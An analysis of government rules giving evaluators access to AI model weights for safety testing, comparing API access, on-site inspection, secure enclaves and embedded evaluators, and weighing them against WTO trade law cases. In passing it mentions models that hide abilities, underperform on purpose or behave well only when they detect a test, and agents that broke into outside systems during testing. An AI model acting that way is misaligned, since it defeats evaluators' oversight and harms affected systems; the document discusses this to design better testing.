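| Ordinary API access | Cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent | Weak | Weak |
| API access with safeguards off and fine-tuning | No view of the model's internal states | Moderate | Strong |
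| Work on the developer's premises | Retesting needs the developer's cooperation | None: the rule already works this way | Very strong |
| Secure enclaves | Hard to use for exploratory tests | Weak | Moderate |
| Resident evaluators | Needs many skilled staff | Weak | Strong, if the law makes it compulsory |
| Developer self-reports | The developer interprets its own evidence | Weak | Weak |
| Another country's test results | Few governments publish enough detail | Moderate, where a good test exists | Moderate, where a good test exists |

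### Testing over the internet

Ordinary API access costs very little and reveals only what the developer already sells. But as the fine-tuning experiments showed, it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and it shows little about what a thief could do with the model. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives Meta's tests of Llama 3 as an example. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its refusals.

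Under a stronger proposal, evaluators would get an interface with the safeguards switched off and a service that retrains (fine-tunes) the model on examples they send. The weights would stay with the developer, which could close the interface at any time. Kembery and colleagues recommend developing fine-tuning services because nobody can recall weights after release.

A panel would have little reason to call this alternative theoretical, because developers already offer parts of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams have used their own methods to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. The UK AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's newest models with their safeguards off.

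An evaluator could use the interface to fine-tune the model, which is the most productive of the deeper tests, and so find much of the hidden knowledge that makes access to weights valuable. But it could not read or suppress the model's internal states, so it would find it harder to tell whether the model behaved well only because it had detected the test. It would also have to send its training examples to the developer. For a test of weapons knowledge, those examples include correct answers to dangerous questions, which a government may not be allowed to share.

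These gaps could justify an inspection order, but the regulator would have to explain what it planned to do that the interface did not allow. An order solely for fine-tuning would be hard to defend if the developer already offered a good fine-tuning service. The deposit rule is much more vulnerable to challenge, because it applies to every model, including those for which the evaluator could learn everything it needed through the interface.

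### Testing on the developer's premises

The complainant's best argument against the deposit rule is that the government could adopt the inspection rule instead, since evaluators can run the same tests on the developer's own machines.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers should show the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict secrecy agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and product testing laboratories.

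On-site testing can work better than testing a deposited copy. AI agents run a model inside a harness, software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator at the developer's office could use the developer's harness, while one with only the deposited weights would have to build its own and might underestimate what the model can do.

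Solaiman also said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights. This is the best argument for letting a government keep a copy, but the government could get most of the same benefit by requiring the developer to preserve the tested version and let the evaluators back in later.

The main cost to the government is staff and travel. A small country might be able to show that sending its few experts abroad for every new model was an undue burden. But that country would probably struggle to protect a collection of the world's most valuable models, so the argument would do little to justify the deposit rule.

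### Can a secure enclave keep both sides' secrets?

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running. For a safety test, the developer and the evaluator would agree on a program, and each would check the attestation. The developer would then send in its weights and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted. The program would run the test, release only the agreed results and delete everything else.

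Paskov and colleagues want evaluation software that does not reveal extra information about the model to the tester, or about the questions to the developer. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training its next model to pass the test. It also avoids the problem of sending classified examples through an ordinary interface.

An enclave can run any test that both sides can specify in advance, including fine-tuning on fixed examples and simple checks of internal states. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would let the regulator check later that the developer released the same version that was tested.

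Exploratory work is harder because evaluators usually choose the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one, and each new program would need the developer's approval. Programs that release more detail also reveal more about the model, so rules loose enough for open-ended research would remove much of the secrecy.

There are technical problems too. A leading model runs on many chips at once, so the protection has to cover the connections between them. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several generations of this kind of hardware. The developer would worry about theft if the machines were in the evaluator's building, and the evaluator would worry about tampering if they were in the developer's. A data centre that neither side controlled would reduce both risks but cost more.

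Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit can offer, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A government that rejected enclaves could cite this judgment, but a deposited copy of the weights does not offer that much confidence either, because a developer could deposit a different version from the one it sells.

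### What do resident evaluators add?

Resident evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with desks, accounts and access to staff, so they can see how the company behaves as well as how the finished model does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organisation that studies deceptive AI, argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the problems behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It adds that some risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Evaluators cannot learn about those procedures from a deposited copy of the model.

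This makes residents more useful against loss of control than against biological misuse, where the main question is what the model knows. Embedding them also takes a lot of skilled labour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person on a single question. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months.

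Residence is clearly less restrictive than the deposit rule because no copy leaves the company. But it may be more intrusive than an inspection order for one model, since the residents see staff, plans and internal discussions. A complainant is therefore unlikely to propose it as a milder version of the inspection rule.

### What do the voluntary arrangements of 2026 show?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides for itself what falls within them.

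Three weeks later, METR published its first results from this deep access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for its conclusions.

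OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the project, they can receive source code, training data and versions of models saved at different stages of training. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out narrower terms for the lab's six-week project. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on their requests for further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce calls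 the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's outside assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That month OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

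A complainant would argue that these arrangements already achieve the aim of a compulsory rule. The regulator would reply that the companies keep control over what outsiders examine and publish. Control over publication is the less serious problem, because a regulator can act on evidence that the public never sees. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, and a regulator in the same position would have seen it too.

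A better reason to reject the alternative is that the company controls the scope of the evaluation, and an evaluator who sees only what the company approves cannot rule out dangers elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The projects are also only a few months old. The published ones focus on the pace of AI research and on whether models misbehave, so they provide little evidence that voluntary access would reveal weapons-related abilities.

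Legally, an alternative also has to be something the regulating government can do, so it cannot rely on a private arrangement that a company may end. The government could pass a law requiring developers to host evaluators and letting the regulator set the scope, but that would be close to the inspection rule. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

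The arrangements are therefore good evidence that developers can give deep access without a copy of the weights leaving their control, but not that a government could safely let companies set the terms. This makes the deposit rule harder to defend and the inspection rule easier to defend. If developers admit outsiders by choice, a panel will find it hard to believe that a similar duty severely restricts trade.

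### Could a regulator rely on someone else's tests?

Self-reports are the cheapest option, since the developer does the testing and the regulator reads the results, but the developer also decides how to describe those results. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

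A complainant could propose that the regulator demand the private version. That would help, but the regulator would still depend on the developer's choice and interpretation of tests. METR drew on the private version and other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". A panel would probably accept self-reports as a sensible first step but not as a replacement for testing.

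Accepting another government's results is a more serious alternative, because it spares developers from repeating the same test in every country. Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to accept the results of other countries' product checks "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the checks give equivalent assurance. Article 6.1 would apply to the deposit rule only if the rule became part of product approval. GATS Article VII allows governments to recognise certifications from other countries but does not require it.

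In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body found that the talks Antigua wanted were not a reasonably available alternative, because their outcome was uncertain. A mutual recognition agreement that nobody has negotiated is unavailable for the same reason. But a government can decide on its own to accept a foreign test, so a complainant could propose that as an alternative.

The regulator would then have to examine the quality of the test. Paskov and colleagues say that a second body should be able to rerun an evaluation, which requires the test's data and code to be released securely, along with a record of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities. Without that information, the regulator could not tell whether a low score meant only that the evaluators had not tried hard enough. The US government would have trouble getting others to accept results from its voluntary scheme while it refuses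 to disclose how the testing works. The UK AI Security Institute's published hacking tests would be a better basis, though a regulator could accept them for cyberattacks and still need its own test for biological weapons.

### An enclave against the deposit rule

Suppose a country adopts the deposit rule to keep models that meaningfully help people make biological weapons off its market. A foreign developer's home government proves that the rule breaches GATS. The regulating country invokes the exception for life and health, offers evidence of the danger, and shows that evaluators can find hidden abilities by fine-tuning a model. The complaining government must then identify a less restrictive alternative.

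It proposes an enclave in a data centre run by a company that both sides accept. Before release, the developer would load its encrypted weights. The regulator's evaluators would load their own questions and training examples, and a program in the enclave would return scores and a fingerprint of the weights. The developer could release the model as soon as it had loaded the weights, so the proposal would cause no more delay than the deposit rule.

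The complainant would argue that this form of access restricts trade less because the evaluator never holds a copy of the weights that someone could steal. It could cite a security update from METR (2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would try much harder to steal a collection of model weights.

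The regulating country would answer that enclaves are too new for a model of this size. That could count as a substantial technical difficulty, but after the ruling against China the country would need evidence, ideally from a failed trial. The country would also argue that the enclave contributes less to safety. An evaluator who suspected that a model was underperforming on purpose could try a new experiment on a deposited copy the same day, while testing in the enclave would require a new program and the developer's consent. The complainant could improve its proposal by having both sides approve a broad set of programs in advance, including several kinds of fine-tuning, and by requiring the developer to reload the model on request.

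The panel might reject the enclave as unproven, but that alone would not save the deposit rule. The complainant needs only one alternative that works, and it could also propose testing on the developer's own premises, which does not depend on new hardware. The regulating country would then have to show that it could not trust developers in general to host the tests.

### The same enclave against the inspection rule

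If the country had instead adopted the inspection rule and the same complainant proposed the same enclave, the enclave would prevent a smaller harm, because the weights already stay on the developer's systems. The remaining risk is that evaluators might learn how the model works and carry that knowledge to a competitor. The complainant could argue that even a small reduction in restrictiveness is enough, since the general exceptions, unlike the SPS Agreement on food safety, contain no express requirement that an alternative be "significantly" less restrictive.

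The regulating country's second answer would be easier to defend. Inspection lets evaluators adjust their tests as they learn, which matters most when a model may be hiding an ability, and the enclave would remove much of that freedom. The country could also cite OpenAI's decision to let Goodfire analyse its model internals as evidence that developers can accept this kind of exposure. A panel would probably find that the enclave did not achieve the same level of protection.

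The demand for source code is easier to attack. The complainant could propose the same inspection without the code, and the regulating country would have to explain why its evaluators needed to read it. One reason might be to check that the software running the model does not give false answers during tests. The enclave's attestation can partly address this by confirming that the test used the same program that serves customers, without anyone reading that program, but it cannot show what the program does. A regulator that needed to know this should say so in the order and limit its demand to the relevant files.

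## Would the rule pass the bar on discrimination and disguised protection?

An access rule that survives the comparison with alternatives must still satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of the general exceptions. Here the panel looks at how officials apply the rule and whom they exempt. Public Citizen counts 12 defences that failed at this stage and 17 that failed because the measure was not necessary or not closely enough related to its aim. Defences that fail the necessity test seldom reach the chapeau, so 12 is a large share of those that did.

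### What does the chapeau forbid?

A government may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The comparison can be between two foreign countries or between a foreign country and the regulating one. Different treatment does not automatically fail. The panel asks why the government treats the countries differently, and above all whether the reason relates to the measure's aim. A government has a good reason if it bans live cattle only from places with an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but not if it bans them from everywhere except its military allies.

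A disguised restriction is a safety rule that serves as cover for protecting local companies. Tribunals have said much less about this part of the chapeau, because the evidence for it is usually also evidence of discrimination.

By the time a panel applies the chapeau, it has usually found that the government discriminated. A government that had breached only a source code clause would be in a better position, because that kind of breach does not depend on discrimination. The panel would still examine the rule's exemptions and enforcement record.

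### Rigid terms and poor procedure

In 1996 the United States extended worldwide its ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their boats to use a device that lets sea turtles escape the nets. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to conserve turtles but found several faults in how American officials applied it.

The officials approved a country only if it adopted essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever the conditions in its waters. They turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from a country without approval. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four Asian countries that complained. It also gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants only four months. Countries that applied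 for approval got no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

A weight-access rule would repeat the first fault if the regulator insisted on its own inspection when the developer's home government had already run equivalent tests and was willing to share the full results. It would repeat the fault over negotiations if the regulator discussed accepting test results only with friendly governments. Under the chapeau, a government that negotiates with some countries has to make a comparable effort with the rest. *US – Gambling* does not contradict this, because its ruling on negotiation concerned only the necessity test.

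The United States kept its ban by applying it differently. It began approving programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and it opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001, when the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement but did not have to conclude one.

### Exemptions that have nothing to do with the aim

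Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres but exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The panel in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* saw no serious problem with the exemption because few such tyres came in. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2007. It agreed that obeying a tribunal is not a random reason for an exemption, but found that this reason had nothing to do with reducing waste tyres and the diseases they help to spread, and that the exemption worked against that aim. *Interpreting the Chapeau of GATT Article XX*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, compares how the panel and the Appellate Body understood the chapeau.

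The EU's own trade agreements could create the same problem. Suppose the Commission demanded weights and source code from American developers but only weights from British ones, to comply with the source code clause in the EU–UK trade agreement. British code is no safer than American code, so the United States could compare this difference in treatment to Brazil's Mercosur exemption. It would not help the EU that few leading developers are British. The safest course would be to limit code demands for every developer to what the strictest of the EU's agreements allows.

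In *US – Gambling*, the problem was the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take remote bets across state lines, although the government insisted that its criminal bans still applied to them. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had not shown that it applied the bans to both foreign and domestic suppliers of remote betting on horse races. USTR's *U.S. Answers to Questions from the Panel* (2006) stressed that this finding was about proof, and that the Appellate Body had expressly not decided whether the Act created an exemption. The United States therefore argued that it could comply by proving its point in a second proceeding, but the compliance panel ruled against it in 2007.

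A government can therefore lose simply because its domestic law is unclear. If it inspected foreign models while a separate statute appeared to exempt a state-backed local laboratory, it would have to prove that its access rule covered that laboratory too. The best evidence would be a record of having inspected the laboratory.

The EU banned seal products because its public objected to cruel hunting, but it exempted products from Inuit hunts. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body found that the EU had not explained how the exemption was consistent with concern for the seals, which can suffer as much in an Inuit hunt as in a commercial one. The criteria were also so vague that products from hunts that were really commercial could qualify. In practice only the Inuit of Greenland benefited, and the EU had done less to help the Canadian Inuit qualify.

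A research exemption in an access rule could go wrong in the same way. It might be open to any non-profit laboratory on paper but depend on an accreditation that only local universities had obtained. The regulator would then have to show that it had made a real effort to help foreign laboratories apply.

### What did the palm oil panels fault?

The most recent rulings are the most useful for AI because they concern a numerical threshold that affected only foreign producers. The EU sets targets for renewable energy in transport, and by 2030 it will stop counting biofuels from crops with a high risk of indirectly causing deforestation. Only palm oil met the definition of high risk. Malaysia and Indonesia, the main producers, brought separate cases. WTO members adopted the panel reports, so they bind the EU, unlike the appealed report on American clean energy credits. Climate Case Chart, a database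 of climate lawsuits, dates the adoption of the Indonesian report to 24 February 2025.

In the Malaysian case, the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024) accepts the threshold itself. The Commission had estimated that a biofuel stops saving carbon once about 14% of the crop's new farmland comes from forest or peat. It cut this figure by 30% as a safety margin to get a threshold of 10%. Palm oil's adjusted score was 41.92%, while soybeans, the next-highest crop, scored 8%. The panel found a "reasonable basis" for the number and did not consider the margin arbitrary, since governments may choose how cautious to be. It also accepted a rule that left out any crop expanding by less than 100,000 hectares a year, because this let the EU concentrate on the worst cases.

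The panel accepted that the policy was necessary to protect life and health, but the EU failed under the chapeau because of how it ran the policy. EU rules required the Commission to review the data by 30 June 2021, and the review was still unfinished when the panel wrote its report. The data covered 2008 to 2016, and Malaysia had since taken steps to limit deforestation. The EU blamed the pandemic, but the panel asked how the pandemic had prevented this review.

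The other faults concerned an exemption for low-risk batches of biofuel. Several of its criteria were so vague that the panel doubted anyone could use them, and the EU had left the details to later legislation. The exemption also expired ten years after a farmer adopted a better growing method. That worked for annual crops, but an oil palm takes about four years to bear fruit and yields most between the ages of seven and sixteen. The EU could not explain why a longer period for such crops would have undermined its aim.

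The panel did accept a separate route for farmers with less than two hectares. Malaysia objected that this definition was too narrow for its own smallholders, but it followed a global study that found 84% of farms are that small. In the Indonesian case, the WTO panel found the same faults under the chapeau.

One panelist thought the majority in both cases had been too lenient, and concluded in the Malaysian case that the policy was a disguised restriction on trade. In a separate opinion in the Indonesian case, the panelist cited a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament called for biofuels from "domestically cultivated" rapeseed and sunflowers. The panelist also gave weight to research that identified EU farmers as beneficiaries, and to internal legal advice in which the Commission had doubted the scientific case for an earlier plan to single out palm oil. A complainant could use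 such internal documents, as well as public speeches, against an AI rule.

Other panels may be less lenient towards AI rules. Shimizu (2026), in a Japanese-language commentary on the two cases, notes that the panels emphasised the global nature of climate policy and asked only whether the EU's distinctions and their application had a reasonable basis. *Biofuelling up the palm oil disputes* likewise argues that the panels were notably receptive to the special characteristics of climate change. Dangers from AI also cross borders, but people agree less about them than about global warming.

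### When is a threshold even-handed?

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. S. 2938 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Most developers above either threshold are American or Chinese, so a European threshold mainly affects foreign companies.

CCIA wants the three USMCA governments to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds of user base or compute power" that disadvantage particular suppliers. In the same proposal, it accepts rules that rely on "reasonable metrics of risk", so the dispute is about whether computing power is a reasonable measure of risk.

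The safety case for a threshold based on computing power is that models trained with more of it can generally do more. A developer also knows how much it used before releasing a model, when nobody may yet have tested the model for dangerous abilities. A threshold spares universities and small companies a burden that would add little to safety. The AI Act's recitals describe computing power as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and provide for the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology improves.

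But computing power is an imperfect guide. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power, and a small model trained on a large model's answers can acquire much of its skill. A specialised biology model could be dangerous far below 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act partly deals with this by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and by letting the Commission designate models below it.

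The palm oil reports suggest that a threshold can catch only foreign companies and still be even-handed, as long as it is based on evidence about the danger and the government applies it to any local company that crosses it. A complainant would say that 10²⁵ fails the first condition because it is a round number and no calculation links it to a particular harm, whereas the 10% figure for palm oil came from a worked estimate. The regulator could answer that the panel asked for a reasonable basis and accepted that the underlying figure was an estimate. It would have a much better answer if test results showed that dangerous abilities start to appear in models of about that size.

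The size of the gap between products also matters. The panel noted that many of Malaysia's alternative figures would not have changed the result, because palm oil scored more than four times the threshold and no other crop reached it. A government setting a threshold for AI could similarly check whether other figures would change which developers the rule covers. If a slightly lower threshold would have covered a local developer whose model is as capable as the foreign ones, the government needs a good safety reason for the one it chose.

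Revenue and user numbers are harder to defend than computing power. A company's income shows whether it can afford an inspection, but not whether its model is dangerous. A government could cite the smallholder route, which the palm oil panel accepted partly because small farmers lack the administrative capacity for a complicated assessment. But those farmers still had to show that they had grown more than they otherwise would have, so the route kept the core of the safeguard. By analogy, a small developer with a dangerous model could get a simpler inspection, more time or public funding, but not a complete exemption. User numbers are relevant to harms that grow with use, such as fraud, but one user may be enough for a biological attack.

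### Open weights, research and state use

Once a developer has published a model's weights, evaluators can download them, so the regulator loses little by exempting that model from an inspection order. The deposit rule is different because it applies before release. If open models were exempt from it, the releases that are hardest to undo would go untested. That would work against the rule's aim, as the Mercosur exemption did.

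An exemption for open models would also affect countries unequally. The French company Mistral and several Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, while the strongest American models are closed. A European exemption would therefore favour Mistral over most of its American rivals. CCIA has asked governments not to disadvantage models for being either open or closed. A safer exemption would cover only models whose weights are already public, and would excuse them only from the duty to supply a copy.

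An exemption for research makes sense if the danger comes from customers, because a model that stays in the laboratory has no customers. It makes much less sense if the regulator also worries about loss of control, because the agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. A rule that exempted all testing would not cover the kind of incident that a regulator would cite to justify the rule.

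An exemption for state use raises the problem from *US – Gambling*. The AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. A government can defend such an exemption if it also covers an American model that its army buys. It would struggle to defend one that applied to the company rather than the use, so that a local defence contractor could sell the same model to the public without inspection.

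### Who does the testing, and can the developer object?

Foreign developers will worry most about evaluators who also work for a local competitor. The EU regulation handles this better than a rule that considered only ties to the company under test, because the Commission must also consider an expert's recent contracts with any other developer. But those contracts don't automatically disqualify the expert, so the Commission could still appoint someone who has a contract with a European rival.

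The European Commission requires lawyers and technical experts who read the file in a case that could end in a fine to report any job they take with the developer concerned or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. The regulation's article on evaluators has no such requirement, although evaluators must keep information secret even after their appointment ends. A complainant could ask why someone who had examined the weights faces fewer restrictions than someone who had read documents about them. A fixed waiting period before evaluators could work for a competitor would remove the problem.

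If a developer objects to an expert, the Commission may dismiss the expert only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to answer the objection or pause the evaluation while it decides. This is still better than the procedure in *US – Shrimp*, because the Commission must give reasons for its access decisions and developers can challenge them in the EU courts. A developer facing a fine also has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. The weak point is timing, because annulling a decision after the evaluation doesn't undo what the evaluator learned from the weights.

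The power to switch off logging makes that worse. The power is neutral as written, but without logs, neither a developer that suspects a leak to a competitor nor the government, which has the burden of proof under the chapeau, would have records showing whether the leak occurred. An independent custodian could keep a sealed log that neither side could read without a court order. The Commission should also apply the same logging policy to European developers, since turning logging off only for American ones would be hard to explain on safety grounds.

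### Design features that the rulings favour

| Feature | Ruling that supports it |
|---|---|
| Publish the evidence behind every threshold, and test whether a slightly different number would change who is caught | Palm oil reports: the panels accepted a number with a reasonable basis |
| Set review dates and meet them | Palm oil reports: the overdue review was a ground for failure |
| Let a developer above the threshold show that its model is not dangerous, under criteria that are ready when the rule takes effect | Palm oil reports: the exemption was too vague to use |
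| Grant exemptions because of lower risk, never because of a trade partnership | *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* |
| Inspect comparable local models and keep a record of it | *US – Gambling* |
| Help foreign laboratories to qualify for exemptions as actively as local ones | *EC – Seal Products* |
| Accept foreign tests that are comparable in effectiveness, and offer every government the same talks and transition period | *US – Shrimp* |
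| Give written reasons, a hearing and an appeal, including over the choice of evaluator | *US – Shrimp* |

A government should also publish its draft and invite comments from abroad, at least for products that contain AI. The palm oil panels found that the EU had breached the TBT Agreement by failing to do this for its biofuel rules.

The deposit rule does better under the chapeau than under the necessity test because it leaves officials little room for favouritism. Its weakness is that it makes no allowance for a developer whose home government forbids the export of weights or has already tested the model thoroughly. The inspection rule can adapt to such cases, but officials choose whom to inspect, so a panel would look closely at the pattern of their orders. If the first ten orders all went to American companies, the regulator would need to show from its files that it had assessed the European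 models by the same criteria.

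## Could a government rely on the security exception instead?

If an access rule failed the chapeau or the comparison with alternatives, the government could try to defend it under the separate security article in trade agreements, which contains neither test. But the WTO versions of that article apply only in a few listed circumstances, and peacetime testing of a commercial AI model is hard to fit into any of them.

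### What the WTO articles allow

The security exceptions in GATT Article XXI, for goods, and GATS Article XIV bis, for services, let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves the judgment of necessity largely to the government, whereas a panel makes that judgment under the general exceptions. The security exceptions also have no chapeau, so the government may treat countries differently, as security measures usually do.

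The action must still fall into one of three categories. Under GATT, it must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) asks students to find the differences between this text and the one in GATS. For AI, the main difference is that GATS covers services that provision a military establishment but has no category for arms. GATS also requires governments to inform other members as fully as possible when they take security measures and when they end them.

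Article 73 of TRIPS repeats the GATT list of security exceptions. It could help a government accused of exposing trade secrets, because TRIPS has no general exceptions. The TBT Agreement instead lists national security among the legitimate aims of a product rule, so a complainant could still argue that a less trade-restrictive rule would work equally well.

### Can a panel review a security claim?

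No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was forcing Ukrainian road and rail cargo for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and was banning some of it. Russia answered that it had acted because of an emergency that began in 2014, and that no panel could review that claim.

The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It accepted that "which it considers" could grammatically apply to the list of circumstances as well as to the word "necessary". But the list would then limit nothing, because a government could declare an emergency whenever it liked. The panel also cited the 1947 negotiations, in which the American delegate wanted to allow genuine security measures but not commercial ones adopted "under the guise of security".

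The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify.

The government has much more freedom over the rest. It can generally decide what its essential security interests are, but it must act in good faith and may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests. It must describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. The measure must also be a plausible response to the emergency, but the panel does not ask whether a less restrictive one would have worked.

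Russia met these conditions. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and the panel found Russia's vague account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report in April 2019.

The plausibility test is lenient, but a government can fail it. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in 2017, and Qatar complained that a Qatari broadcaster could not protect its copyright in Saudi Arabia. In 2020 a panel accepted that stopping Saudi lawyers from representing the broadcaster was a plausible part of ending contact with Qataris. It did not accept this of the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes, because Saudi officials could have prosecuted the channel without dealing with any Qatari. The report was never adopted, because the two countries settled.

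### How grave must the emergency be?

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate complaints, and the panel reports on all four were issued on 9 December 2022. The United States had argued that the world's oversupply of steel was an emergency (Johnson, *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*). The panel required a situation at least comparable in gravity to war (Kobayashi, in Japanese). Its report on China's complaint concluded that the United States had not shown one (WTO, 2022), and the other three reports reached the same conclusion on Article XXI, the security exception (Alexander, 2023).

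Another WTO panel ruled that month, in *US – Origin Marking*, on a 2020 American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be marked "China". The United States had cited the loss of freedom and democracy there. The panel described international relations as a scale from friendly to completely broken down, and held that an emergency must be at or near a breakdown. It pointed out that the United States still had agreements with Hong Kong on tax, parcel delivery and air services, and that a 2020 American sanctions law expressly excluded restrictions on imports. The panel found that many governments were highly concerned about Hong Kong, but that the situation had not reached the "threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in the South China Morning Post).

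The two panels interpreted "emergency" differently, which could affect an AI case. The Russian panel linked an emergency to military interests or to law and public order. The origin marking panel did not require that link and looked only at how badly relations between states had deteriorated, whatever the cause. On that approach, proving that a model was dangerous would help a government little unless the danger had damaged its relations with other countries.

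The United States appealed the steel and origin marking reports to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear cases, so they bind nobody.

### The American position

The United States maintains that each country is the only judge of its own security. After the origin marking ruling, its trade spokesman said it would keep the label and "not cede" such decisions to the WTO (Semafor, *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*).

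The United States made the same argument in the dispute over its clean energy subsidies. It defended most of the disputed conditions on moral grounds, but it invoked Article XXI for a rule that denied a tax credit to electric cars with battery materials from certain foreign entities, including those under Chinese jurisdiction. In its WTO submission of October 2025, it argued that the panel could only record that the United States had invoked the exception. The panel never decided the point, because Congress had already ended the electric car credit, as SpaceWar reported.

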